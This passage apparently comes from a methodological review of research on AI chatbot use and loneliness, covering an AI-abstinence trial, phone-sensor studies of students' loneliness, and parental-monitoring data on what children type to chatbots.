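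Comparing people who read the same message gives −0.10 in both rows. De Quidt and colleagues propose this comparison as a way to estimate the effect itself, because the message gives both groups the same belief about what the researchers want. The comparison works only if both groups respond to the message equally.

Those limits are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that demand pushed the two groups in opposite directions. It's also unclear how well a figure from brief money games applies to a loneliness scale. Changing an answer on a questionnaire costs people no money, so they might be more willing to do it. But steering the answers to 20 questions, some of them reversed, is harder than steering a single choice about money.

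An easier check is to ask people what they thought the study was for. At the end of the Facebook experiment, 62% of each group either thought the researchers had no particular agenda or weren't sure whether they had one. The effects were no different among participants who believed the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad. Allcott and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and participants who give the answers they think researchers want might be too polite to accuse them of an agenda. Zhao and colleagues report neither check in their main paper. A repeat of the trial could include either, but the messages would be the better test.

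### Eighty dollars against $5.71

People in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied. Controls earned $5.71, the same daily rate for one day. People in both groups could also earn up to $22.25 for the surveys, so completing every survey brought the total to about $102 in the two-week group and $28 in the control group.

The money seems to have affected who stayed. In the two-week group, 263 of 306 people (86%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 controls (74%). Giving the controls a short break is supposed to prevent this difference in dropout, and it worked better in the 2020 social-media experiments, where the payments were $150 and $25 and the gap was about two percentage points. In the earlier Facebook experiment, fewer than 2% of people failed to finish, even though the controls received nothing for the four weeks. But participants had already completed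 two surveys before learning their group, and anyone who dropped out would lose a $15 completion payment. A similar bonus might have kept more controls in Zhao's trial.

The missing controls could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the most sociable or the most miserable left. Economists often estimate the worst case with a method called Lee bounds. It trims the group with the better response rate until the rates match, first by removing the highest scorers and then, in a second calculation, the lowest scorers. Here that means dropping about 36 of the 263 people who finished the long break. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate with starting scores at 0.73, as in Russell's data, removing 36 people from one end shifts the adjusted average by about 0.17 SD. An effect of −0.10 SD at the final survey could then range from −0.27 to +0.07 SD.

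Dropout is very unlikely to be as lopsided as that. Zhao and colleagues assumed instead that people who dropped out resembled people who stayed and had given similar answers. Their main model also used the answers that people gave before dropping out. This is reasonable, but it would not account for someone who left because of a change they had not yet reported in a survey, such as a new relationship.

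Payment can affect people's answers as well as the response rate. The $80 gave people a reason to hide a lapse, and they could also have spent it on a few dinners with friends before the follow-up survey. At follow-up, the two-week group scored 0.18 SD higher than the control group on both feeling competent and feeling in control of their lives, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects may take time to develop. Pride in having finished a hard and well-paid task could also contribute. A fairer test would pay both groups the same total.

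### Phones and other ways round the block

The browser extension blocked 36 AI websites in Chrome, but it couldn't block phone apps or sites opened in another browser. To catch some of that use, it checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations started on other devices.

A message to ChatGPT from a phone would therefore count as a violation, but a question to the Claude or Gemini app or a chat on a second ChatGPT account would count only if the person admitted it. Of the people who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the controls had no detected or admitted violation. Because $80 was at stake, the 81% is best read as an upper limit on compliance.

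Checking whether people stayed off Facebook was easier than checking whether they stay off AI assistants. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers' software checked about four times a day whether each public profile still existed. For the 2020 experiments, Meta switched off the accounts itself and could see from its own records who came back. An AI assistant leaves no public sign that someone is using it, and people can switch to a rival within seconds.

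The main analysis compared participants by assigned group, including those who broke the rules, which dilutes the effect. If people with a violation got no benefit, the effect on the rest would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.81, or 0.12 SD. The true correction is probably smaller, because a single message counted as a violation, and someone who sent only one still went without AI for most of the two weeks. Undetected use would dilute the effect further, so imperfect blocking is more likely to have masked a benefit than to have created a false one.

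### People who were willing to stop

The researchers screened 7,900 people on Prolific and invited 1,250. To qualify, people had to use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The second condition excluded anyone who couldn't do their job without an assistant, and probably many who would have missed a chatbot's company.

Such a condition can exclude many people, as it did in the 2018 Facebook experiment. Allcott and colleagues asked people for the lowest payment they would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks. The median was $100, but almost a fifth wanted more than $500. Only the 61% who would accept less than $102 entered the main comparison. Within that group, the effects were not consistently larger or smaller for people who valued Facebook more. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison can't show how leaving Facebook would affect people who wanted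 more than $500.

The results from Zhao's trial therefore apply best to people who use AI for practical tasks and could manage without it. They also describe what happens when one person stops using AI while the people around them continue. For example, a participant who asks a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT may well get an answer that the colleague found using ChatGPT.

### Does AI displace other people?

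Some participants described, in their own words, the displacement that the researchers had in mind. Without AI, they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's responses (about 20 people) mentioned turning to others for something they would have asked AI. More (18.8%) described seeking out company in general, and 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. Overall, 41.5% said their social interactions had improved, and 42.3% noticed little or no change.

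Zhao and colleagues also tested whether extra socialising halfway through the break explained lower loneliness at the end. The indirect effect through time spent socialising was −0.025 SD, about a quarter of the main effect, and its interval only just excluded zero. The indirect effect through satisfaction with social contact was −0.054 SD, but being satisfied with one's social contact is nearly the same thing as not feeling lonely. The trial did not randomly assign people to socialise more, so a third factor could have affected both socialising and loneliness. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

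The break's effect on loneliness was unrelated to how long people used AI each day. If AI displaced social contact by taking up time, the heaviest users should have gained most. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.11, p = 0.021). Perhaps people gradually lose the habit of asking others, which would fit the idea that AI replaces exchanges with people better than the idea that it takes up time. But participants estimated their own daily use, which is much harder to remember than account age, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a link.

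Phone records from the social-media experiments are another reason not to assume that people who give up an app spend the time offline. In 2018, people who gave up Facebook reported spending less time on other online activities and more time offline, including with friends and family. For the 2020 experiments, Allcott and colleagues tracked app use on the phones of more than a quarter of participants. Giving up Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day, but total app use fell by only 9 minutes because people moved to other apps. Giving up Instagram didn't significantly reduce total app use. The pandemic may have limited what people could do offline in 2020. Similar tracking in an AI trial would show whether people who stop using ChatGPT spend less time on screens.

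A much larger French trial tested displacement by adding AI use instead of removing it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The rest carried on as usual. Loneliness and the number of dinners eaten alone rose in the AI group, while life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

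The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) sets out two opposing hypotheses without favoring either: AI conversations may replace time with other people, or they may help people seek it. The survey measured time alone by asking how many dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days, which they can count more reliably than they can estimate minutes. This was still a self-report, as was the number of days on which people talked to the AI, because the researchers had no access to the conversations.

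Demand effects are a less likely explanation here than in Zhao's trial. People asked to confide in a chatbot every day will probably assume that it is supposed to help, and they rated the conversations as pleasant, yet they reported more loneliness. In Zhao's trial, the result matched what participants would most obviously have guessed the researchers expected.

But the French control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of spending time each day on one's own problems. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Writing in a diary could do the same, so a third group keeping a journal, like the one in Li's trial of Sam, would have shown whether the chatbot itself caused the effect.

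## Inferring students' loneliness and social contact from phone sensors

In the trials where participants gave up AI or confided in it, they counted their own encounters and the dinners they ate alone. A phone could record social contact without relying on what people remember or want to report. Researchers have tested this mostly on university students, who nearly all carry smartphones and are easy to recruit. The student studies discussed here did not examine AI use, but a study of AI use that relied on phone data would face the same problems they did.

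### How signals become social measures

A phone records events, such as a six-minute call at 7:14 p.m., and researchers write rules to turn those events into measures of socialising. Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019) describe their rules in unusual detail in *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*. They followed 160 first-year students at an American university for a 16-week semester, using a phone app and a Fitbit wristband.

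Calls and text messages need the least interpretation. The app logged the number of calls and texts and how long the calls lasted. Students supplied the phone numbers of relatives and close friends, so the researchers could distinguish calls to them from other calls. But a log of ordinary calls misses those made through WhatsApp or Discord, so a student who switches to WhatsApp will seem to have stopped calling her friends.

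Bluetooth gives a rough idea of who is nearby, because a phone can detect other devices within a short distance. The app scanned every ten minutes. Doryab and colleagues scored each device by the number of days on which it appeared and how often it appeared on those days, then used an algorithm to sort the devices into two or three groups by score. When there were three groups, they assumed that the top group was the student's own devices, the middle group belonged to partners, roommates or classmates, and the lowest group belonged to other people. However, a roommate's wireless speaker could also end up in the middle group, and the phone of a close friend who visits every other Sunday would probably be put in the lowest.

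The researchers assumed that a student's home was where their phone spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m. They also outlined campus buildings on a map, including two houses that hosted many social events. Their "social duration" measure counted students as social if they spent at least 20 minutes in a residential building or green space and the phone's microphone detected voices or noise for at least 80% of that time. This measure could include an hour alone in a dorm room with a loud fan, and it would exclude dinner at a restaurant in town.

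On Android phones, a research app can also log when someone opens and closes each app, which gives the total time they spend on messaging and social media each day. Time spent comforting a friend counts the same as time spent scrolling through a group chat the person never writes in.

### A day of detected conversation

*StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used phone microphones to estimate how much conversation took place near 48 students in a programming class at Dartmouth College. Each phone split the sound into 15-millisecond frames and calculated acoustic features from them. A statistical model then labelled stretches of sound as speech or not speech, and a second program grouped the speech into conversations. The software kept the number and length of the conversations but not the words. The researchers used location data to exclude conversations during lectures, then added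 up the remaining minutes for each day.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the daily score could go wrong for one student.

| Activity | Minutes of her own conversation | Minutes in the daily score |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 0 | 0 |
| Lunch with friends in a noisy canteen | 40 | 25 |
| Reading alone in a café, next to a talkative table | 0 | 20 |
| Watching a series alone | 0 | 35 |
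| Evening walk with a friend, phone left charging | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The total is only 20% too low, but just 25 of the 80 minutes came from a conversation she took part in. Errors like these mostly add noise if they are unrelated to AI use, but they can bias estimates of its effects if AI use changes them. The StudentLife software didn't identify speakers, so it would probably have counted a spoken exchange with a chatbot as conversation. In a trial of ChatGPT's voice mode, a measure like this could show an increase in social contact among people who were alone and talking to the chatbot.

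### Early links with loneliness

Wang and colleagues compared the phone data with scores on the 20-item UCLA scale. Students who were physically active for more of the day tended to be less lonely at the end of the term (a correlation of −0.39, or −0.46 for evening activity). Conversation was not significantly correlated with loneliness, but students who were around more of it during the day tended to be less stressed and less depressed.

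Only 37 students completed the loneliness scale at the end, so the true correlation behind the −0.39 could be anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.1. None of the sensor measures correlated significantly with loneliness at the start of term, even though average loneliness barely changed over the term (40.5 and 40.9 out of 80). The researchers also tested many combinations of sensor, time of day and survey, so some of the significant results may be due to chance.

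Doryab and colleagues gave their software the simpler task of sorting students into those who scored above 40 on the UCLA scale and those who scored 40 or below. It classified 80.2% of them correctly at the end of the semester. Putting every student in the above-40 group would have been right for 58.8%, so the phone and Fitbit data seem to have helped. But the software had 77,805 features to choose from, nearly 500 for every student. The researchers tested it on students whose data they had not used to train it, but they also tried 120 combinations of sensors and reported the best results, which tends to make accuracy look higher than it would be in a new group.

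They also report 88.4% accuracy in detecting changes in loneliness over the semester, which would matter more for a study of AI, but this figure is hard to interpret. They define a change as crossing the cut-off of 40 and count 13 students who did so. If that count is right, a program that always predicted "no change" would have been about 92% accurate. But the count looks wrong, because if six students had moved into the lonelier group and seven had moved out, the group would have shrunk by one, and it shrank by eight.

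### Lonely in a crowd

In *Improving Prediction of Real-Time Loneliness and Companionship Type Using Geosocial Features*, Wu, Barczyk and colleagues (2020) studied momentary loneliness in 129 students at the University of Texas at Austin. They asked the students up to four times a day whether they felt lonely and whom they had been with, then examined Bluetooth and location data from the 15 minutes before each response.

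Students felt at least a little lonely in 35% of the moments they spent alone and 26% of those they spent with others. Because they were with others more often than alone, 57% of all lonely moments happened in company. Students were more likely to feel lonely when more Bluetooth devices were nearby, perhaps because they were among strangers in public places. A researcher who used the number of nearby devices to measure companionship would have wrongly concluded that students were more likely to feel lonely with others than alone.

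The best model used how often, when and where the phone had previously detected each nearby Bluetooth device. Given one moment when a student felt lonely and one when they didn't, it would rank the lonely moment higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did slightly worse at detecting whether a student was alone (71%) and whether they were with someone close to them (67%). This is odd, because Bluetooth and location data should be better indicators of company than of feelings.

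One possible reason is that the Texas researchers trained the model partly on each student's own earlier answers, so it may have learned which students often reported loneliness and identified them from their habits. Consistent with this, its accuracy for loneliness rose as answers accumulated, while its accuracy for company did not. Such a model could help a counselling service identify lonely students, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a particular student became lonelier after starting to use a chatbot.

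### Predicting loneliness scores in Melbourne

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, tried to predict students' actual scores on the eight-item UCLA scale, which range from 8 to 32. They recruited 151 University of Melbourne students, who completed the scale in weeks 7 and 17 of a semester. They used phone data from the two weeks before each questionnaire, covering apps, battery, calls, typing, location, messages and screen use. Removing dropouts and people with fewer than seven days of data left 88 students.

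The study used two kinds of model. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it was trained on data from the whole group. Its average error was 3.29 points at midterm and 3.98 at the end of the semester. It relied mostly on how often students unlocked their phones and how long the phones stayed unlocked.

The second was Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google language model, which predicted the student's answers from a written summary of data from one sensor at a time. Without an example, its average error ranged from 7.4 points with screen or battery data to 11.1 with typing data, and its predictions were nearly always too high. When the researchers gave it the same student's midterm phone data and answers as a single example, its errors at the end of the semester fell by 25% to 42%.

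These figures mean little without a baseline, and the paper doesn't report one. *Eating Together, Eating Alone*, a survey of British students, reports a mean of 18.3 and an SD of 4.9 on the eight-item scale. If the Melbourne scores had a similar spread and were normally distributed, guessing the mean for every student, without any phone data, would be off by 0.8 SD, or 3.9 points, on average.

Another simple baseline would be to predict that each student's score stays the same as at midterm. If scores ten weeks apart correlate at 0.73, the correlation Russell found for scores a year apart, the typical error would be about 2.9 points.

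| Method | Average error at the end of the semester, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini, phone data only | 7.4 to 11.1 |
| Gemini, with one personal example | 5.2 to 7.2 |
| Random forest | 4.0 |
| Guessing the average for everyone | About 3.9 (estimate) |
| Repeating the midterm score | About 2.9 (estimate) |

So at the end of the semester, the random forest was probably no better than guessing the average for every student. At midterm it may have been about 16% better. The error from guessing the average would be larger if loneliness varied more in Melbourne than in the British survey. In Fang's ChatGPT trial, for instance, the SD was equivalent to about 6.2 points, which would make that error 4.9 points.

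However, the random forest's reported errors are probably too low. The researchers treated each measure on each day as a separate feature, which gave them 1,064 features for 88 students. They removed the least useful features one by one and reported the lowest error they reached. Six features remained at midterm, including the shortest time the phone stayed unlocked on day 4 and on day 13. None of the six was among the eleven that remained at the end of the semester. There is no obvious reason why day 13 would be more closely related to loneliness than day 12, so chance probably influenced the selection.

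The gain from a personal example is also less impressive than it looks, because the example included the student's earlier loneliness score. Gemini would probably have done better by copying the old answers and ignoring the phone data. To test whether the phone data added anything, the researchers could have given Gemini only the old answers and compared the errors.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that phones capture social loneliness, such as lacking companions, better than emotional loneliness, such as feeling left out. They base this on accuracies of 41.27% on one item and 39.68% on another. Those percentages match 26 and 25 correct predictions out of 63, so the difference could come from a single student.

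### How objective is a predicted score?

Papers in this field often present phone data as a way to avoid the biases of questionnaires. *Unmasking the Nuances of Loneliness* (2024) calls passive sensing "an unfiltered lens into an individual's behavior and well-being". *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices* describes its data as "fully objective", although the researchers trained their model on 30 students' reports of their own loneliness, given several times a day.

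The claim is fair for a count of screen unlocks, but a predicted loneliness score still depends on the questionnaires used to train the software. *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques*, a review of the field, describes the evidence for the validity of loneliness scales as relatively limited. Much of that evidence consists of correlations between scale scores and answers to direct questions about being lonely.

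Random errors in the questionnaire make it harder for software to classify students accurately. In Doryab's study, UCLA scores had an SD of 10.4 at the end of the semester. If the scale's reliability was 0.92, in the middle of the range that Russell reported, a typical score contained about 3 points of random error. A student whose score would be 42 without that error would score 40 or below about 30% of the time. The software would then learn from the wrong label, and a correct classification of that student would count as a mistake.

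The software can also learn systematic errors. Suppose lonely men tend to deny being lonely. Software trained on their answers will learn to treat the way they use their phones as a sign that someone isn't lonely, and will repeat the mistake in every later study that uses it.

Phone data would help reduce demand effects in a trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues if researchers trained a model on other people and fixed it before the trial began. Participants could then change the model's predictions only by changing what they do, not by shading their answers.

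*Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026) used phone data only to measure time spent in apps, and asked participants about their feelings. Its 190 participants, aged 18 to 24, uploaded screenshots of their phone's record of time spent in each app. For a week, they also received three short surveys a day about their most important recent interaction. They averaged about two and a half hours a day on social media and messaging apps, and those who spent longer on them had more symptoms of anxiety (a coefficient of 0.29). Total phone time showed no such link, so it helped to know which apps people were using.

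On a 100-point scale, people felt 6.5 points less happy and 5.5 points less included after interacting online than in person. The researchers didn't measure loneliness, and participants answered only 65% of the surveys. The screenshots also gave only weekly totals, so the researchers couldn't match an evening on Instagram to how someone felt that evening. But participants reported their own feelings, which makes the results much easier to interpret than a loneliness score predicted by software. A similar study could record time in ChatGPT or Replika and ask about loneliness and company during the day.

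### The cost of a weak proxy

A phone-based index that is only loosely related to loneliness could still be useful in a very large trial. Suppose that the index has a correlation of 0.3 with loneliness, a little below the correlations in StudentLife, and that AI use affects the index only by affecting loneliness. Measured in SD:

effect on the index = 0.3 × effect on loneliness

If giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD, as in Zhao's trial, the index will fall by only 0.03 SD. The sample size a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial using the index would need (0.10 ÷ 0.03)², or about 11 times as many people. Without adjusting for starting scores, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require roughly 17,400 people in each group, instead of the 1,570 needed for an effect of 0.10 SD.

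A study with a better index would need fewer people. If we take the midterm result from Melbourne at face value and use the British SD, it implies a correlation of about 0.54, which would require only 3.4 times the sample, but the end-of-semester result implies a correlation of about zero.

AI use may also change the index without changing loneliness. The Melbourne model relied heavily on how long phones stayed unlocked, and people who give up ChatGPT may keep their phones unlocked for less time simply because they aren't using it. If this alone lowered the index by 0.10 SD, a researcher who divided by 0.3 to convert the change into loneliness would report a fall of 0.33 SD, even if loneliness hadn't changed.

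Phone sensors are more promising for testing whether AI use displaces social contact, because contact is a behavior. In Zhao's trial, Bluetooth and location data could have provided a check on participants' reports of seeing more of other people, but only a rough one, because being in a crowd can easily look like socializing in these data.

Nobody appears to have published such a check, or any other study that compares AI use with social behavior recorded by phone sensors. Researchers have recorded AI use on phones, for example through a parental monitoring app, but it is still unknown whether heavier users spend more evenings at home or are around fewer familiar people.

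### iPhones, Android phones and missing days

Apple gives research apps less access to a phone's data than Android does. In the Texas study, 929 of the original 1,058 students had iPhones, which didn't provide Bluetooth, call or text records. The analysis therefore used only the other 12%, about two-thirds of whom were men. The StudentLife researchers avoided this problem by lending Android phones to students. Of the 48 students who finished, 37 carried a second phone for ten weeks, and their data were only slightly less complete than those of students using their own Android phones (81% against 87%).

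Comparing Android phones with iPhones can introduce other errors. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, Alexander, Linkersdörfer and colleagues (2024) tracked American teenagers with an average age of 14. Their tracking software could record time in each app only on Android, so they counted keystrokes on both systems as a substitute. On Android, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.33. Keystroke counts miss reading and watching, and would also miss spoken conversations with a chatbot.

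iPhone and Android owners also differ. In that study, 51% of iPhone users came from households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 30% of Android users, and iPhone users were more likely to be girls. Alexander and colleagues report that 87% of American teenagers use iPhones, so results from Android phones alone may not apply to most of them.

Even compatible phones leave gaps in the data. In Texas, only 4,057 of the 7,309 survey answers had both Bluetooth and location data to match. Researchers often can't tell whether a gap means that nothing happened or that the phone failed to record something. Alexander and colleagues counted a day as missing only if it had no data at all, to avoid discarding days when a teenager really had left the phone alone. But under this rule, an ordinary day would look like a day of light use if the app crashed at noon.

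Doryab and colleagues filled many of the gaps with −1, because the real values were all above zero. Logistic regression, one of their two algorithms, treats −1 as an actual amount, so it would count a missing call log as slightly fewer than zero calls. In Melbourne, the researchers warned Gemini that some zeros might be missing values. These errors will distort the results if lonely students are more likely to let their phones run out of battery, or if sociable students are more likely to leave theirs at home.

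Researchers can contact participants whose data is missing, but this makes passive sensing less passive. The StudentLife team emailed students whose phones had stopped uploading data or had stayed in a dorm room all day, and offered prizes to those who supplied the most data. This probably improved the records, but it also reminded students that researchers were tracking their phones' locations.

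### Privacy, including for people nearby

Location data are hard to make anonymous. Even after the researchers had removed a student's name, someone trying to identify the student could find their home with the same rule that Doryab and colleagues used. The same records can reveal nights spent elsewhere or weekly visits to a clinic.

Bluetooth extends the tracking to people who never joined the study. In Texas, phones detected an average of 67 different devices in each 15-minute window. The app hid each device's address by scrambling it into a code, but the same device always got the same code because the researchers needed to know how often, when and where a student had been near it. The data could therefore contain a partial record, without names, of where a roommate or a regular café customer had been, and these people had not consented to it.

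Researchers who use phone microphones to detect conversation have to choose between privacy and accuracy. The StudentLife phones processed sound as it arrived and kept no recordings of what people said, which protected the privacy of students and people nearby. Without recordings, however, researchers could not check whether 35 minutes of detected conversation had come from a television. Keeping short recordings would let them measure such errors, but any friends and strangers recorded would also have to consent.

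Researchers can similarly reduce the risk from location data by having the phone calculate the hours spent at home each day and then delete the coordinates. But if they later find that the phone recorded a boyfriend's flat as home by mistake, they cannot correct the totals.

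## Recording children's chatbot use through a parental monitoring app

A phone can record what its owner types into a chatbot, but it can't detect whether they are lonely or among friends. Two studies from 2026 used data from Aura, an American company whose app lets parents monitor and restrict what their children do on phones and tablets. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, by Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (the usage study), measured how many children used AI apps and for how long. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (the message study), analysed what children typed.

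Neither study included questions for children about loneliness, mood or friends, so both measure exposure rather than wellbeing. Their main advantage is that they include children under 13, whom most surveys leave out.

### How the app identifies chatbot use

Aura offers families a replacement keyboard that captures what a child types across apps. Aura can link the text to the app's app store identifier to distinguish a message to Character.AI from a text to a friend. The keyboard also records how long the child was actively typing. Unlike the Bluetooth and call records in the Texas student study, this method works on iPhones, and 98.6% of the children in the message study used Apple devices.

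The app also uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a device's internet traffic through an intermediary. The intermediary can usually detect which service the device is contacting, even when encryption hides the messages. But recognising an app from its traffic takes a lot of work, and Aura could do it accurately only for ChatGPT.

The usage study therefore relied on typing data for all apps and added network data for ChatGPT. The paper doesn't explain how the study combined the two. If network data contributed to the minutes, ChatGPT's total may include reading time that the totals for other apps leave out.

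### Eleven seconds a day

The usage study covered 6,488 children between September 2024 and April 2025, leaving out the main holidays. Each had at least 14 days of keyboard data, and the average was 141 days. A child counted as a user after typing in an AI app for at least one minute.

| Age | Children | Used an AI app | Mean minutes a day (users only) | Median minutes a day (users only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
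| 4–7 | 215 | 5.6% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 8–9 | 522 | 9.4% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20.5% | 2.50 | 0.14 |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42.0% | 2.45 | 0.17 |
| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50.4% | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| All | 6,488 | 31.9% | 2.37 | 0.18 |

The median of 0.18 minutes is about 11 seconds a day, or 25 minutes over 141 days. The mean is 13 times higher because a few children used AI far more than the rest. Children aged 10 to 12 had the highest mean use, but those aged 15 to 17 had the highest median.

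The published quartiles imply that the heaviest quarter of users accounted for at least 89% of all the recorded time. A quarter of users averaged no more than 0.04 minutes a day, half no more than 0.18 and three-quarters no more than 0.84. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, more than the lightest 1,036 users put together.

The abstract gives the heaviest use as "over 40 minutes a day", which seems to come from adding three SDs to the mean for weekend use. Use doesn't follow the bell curve that this calculation assumes, since one SD below the overall mean is minus eight minutes. The number of children who averaged more than 30, 60 or 120 minutes would have been more useful.

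Average use can also fall while harm rises. Suppose 99 children chat for one minute a day and one child chats for 140 minutes, which gives an average of 2.39 minutes. If the 99 cut down to half a minute and the heavy user goes up to 180, the average falls to 2.30. A company could report that children were using its chatbot less, even though the child most likely to be in trouble was using it more.

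Average outcomes have the same problem. If heavy use made 2% of users lonelier by 0.5 SD and had no effect on anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.01 SD. Detecting that rise would take about 100 times as many people as detecting the 0.10 SD effect in Zhao's trial. Researchers worried about heavy users need to recruit them deliberately.

For most of the children, AI can't have replaced much time with friends. AI apps accounted for only 0.4% of all smartphone use, and children spent an average of 1.5 minutes on AI for every 100 minutes on social apps.

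### What children typed

The message study covered 3,363 children who used at least one of 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The researchers grouped the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model from OpenAI then checked each user-app-day for 11 themes, and a theme counted if it appeared at least once.

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of children |
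|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62.2% | 83.1% |
| Violence | 15.3% | 20.9% |
| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| General role-play | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6.2% | 25.3% |
| Only a greeting, or nothing of substance | 5.5% | 33.4% |
| Requests for sexual content or information | 3.2% | 15.7% |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3.1% | 12.4% |
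| Help with real social situations | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| Support with anger or frustration | 1.5% | 8.2% |

More children treated a chatbot as a friend (852) than engaged in sexual role-play with one (544), but sexual role-play appeared on more than twice as many user-app-days. Children who did it averaged nearly 12 such days each, compared with about three for friend-like conversations. "15% of use" therefore means something very different from "15% of children", and a headline writer could easily confuse the two.

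Some of the themes are also broad. The violence theme includes a punch in an adventure story, and the examples of sexual content include "What is a condom?" and a request for a picture of a naked girl. Maheux and colleagues found the highest word counts on days with violence or sexual role-play and treated these counts as a sign of greater engagement. But telling a story takes more words than asking for help with a sum, so the difference may partly reflect the type of writing.

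Loneliness appears only as part of a theme that also covers sadness and anxiety. A lonely child may never mention feeling lonely to a chatbot, so the theme's low share doesn't mean that few of the children were lonely. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some children may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for support.

The researchers tested the language model by comparing its labels with human labels on 360 user-app-days. Its macro-F1 score was 0.807. An F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro version gives every theme equal weight.

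If a theme were present on 30 out of 1,000 days, and the model found 80% of those days and was right about 80% of the days it flagged, it would find 24, miss six and wrongly flag six others. Its total would still be correct, at 30, so the overall percentages could be fairly accurate even if many individual children had the wrong label. An average across themes can also hide one that the model detects poorly.

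The human coders didn't always agree either. They gave exactly the same set of labels to 80% of the records they both read. They agreed on 96.1% of individual yes-or-no labels, but rare labels inflate this figure, because two coders agree on a rare label whenever neither applies it, which is almost always. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.704.

Violence and role-play made up a larger share of use among younger children. Sexual role-play, for example, appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days among those under 12. But these age groups included only 429 children, and some of their parents may have installed Aura because they were already worried. Older teenagers may also be better at hiding such chats, such as by using a friend's phone.

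### What the keyboard misses

The recorded minutes cover only part of what children do with AI.

| What happens | What the studies record |
|---|---|
| A child reads a chatbot's long reply | No typing |
| A child talks to a chatbot aloud | No typing |
| A child uses a chatbot in a web browser | Nothing, because the studies covered only apps |
| A child uses the chatbot inside Snapchat | Nothing, because AI isn't the app's main purpose |
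| A child switches to the phone's own keyboard | Missing data |
| A sister borrows the phone to use ChatGPT | Use by the phone's owner |

Reading time alone could add a lot to an estimate based on typing. On a typical user-app-day, a child sent six messages of about seven words each. Typing them at 30 words a minute would take less than a minute and a half. If the chatbot answered each message with 150 words, reading the replies at 240 words a minute would take nearly four minutes. Typing would then be about a quarter of the total time spent typing and reading.

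The share could be higher in role-play, where children write more, so comparisons between types of app may also be misleading. Pew Research Center (2025) recorded adults' web browsing through a VPN, but its data had a different gap because it left out apps.

The keyboard doesn't capture the chatbot's replies, so it's unclear whether a child who types a violent message started the scene or is responding to something the chatbot wrote. Providers can examine both sides of a conversation in their own logs, but researchers can't tell from Aura's data whether a model encouraged or discouraged a dangerous idea. This seriously limits the data's use for judging a model's safety.

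Missing days are also hard to interpret. Suppose a girl chats for 30 minutes on each of ten days in a 30-day month, but uses the phone's own keyboard on six of them. Her true average is ten minutes a day. Researchers would get four minutes if they counted the six missing days as zeros, and five if they left those days out. Children may be most likely to switch keyboards for the conversations they most want to hide, so Maheux and colleagues expect their data to under-represent explicit chats.

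When a child shares a device, the app can record other people's use as the child's. The message study lists eight users as one-year-olds, who were presumably older children with the wrong birth year or toddlers whose relatives used the device. Sharing may be more common elsewhere. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, 40% said they had let other teachers use the chatbot on their phones. The owner's log then overstates their use, and the borrower's use isn't recorded as theirs.

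### Recorded use compared with what people report

The best evidence on the accuracy of self-reports comes from research on older digital media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that asked people about their use of phones, social media and similar technology and also logged that use. Across 66 comparisons, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. Questionnaires on problematic use correlated even less with logged use (0.25), though they are meant to measure something other than time.

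If people's errors in reporting their media use are random, a true correlation of 0.20 between use and loneliness would shrink to about 0.08 when researchers rely on those reports. But Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy depended on their wellbeing, and errors of this kind could create a false link between use and unhappiness.

Self-reported minutes can correlate highly with logged minutes and still be inaccurate. In one small study in the review, people who reported more use generally had used more (the correlation was 0.87), but they reported an average of 73 minutes when the logs showed four. Average reports came within 5% of the logged figure in only three of 49 comparisons. They were too high about as often as too low, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

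The accuracy of self-reports may depend on how people are asked. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared self-reports from 495 adolescents with three weeks of their phone logs. On average, the social media use they reported just after the logging period didn't differ significantly from the logs, but the use they reported for the past year did.

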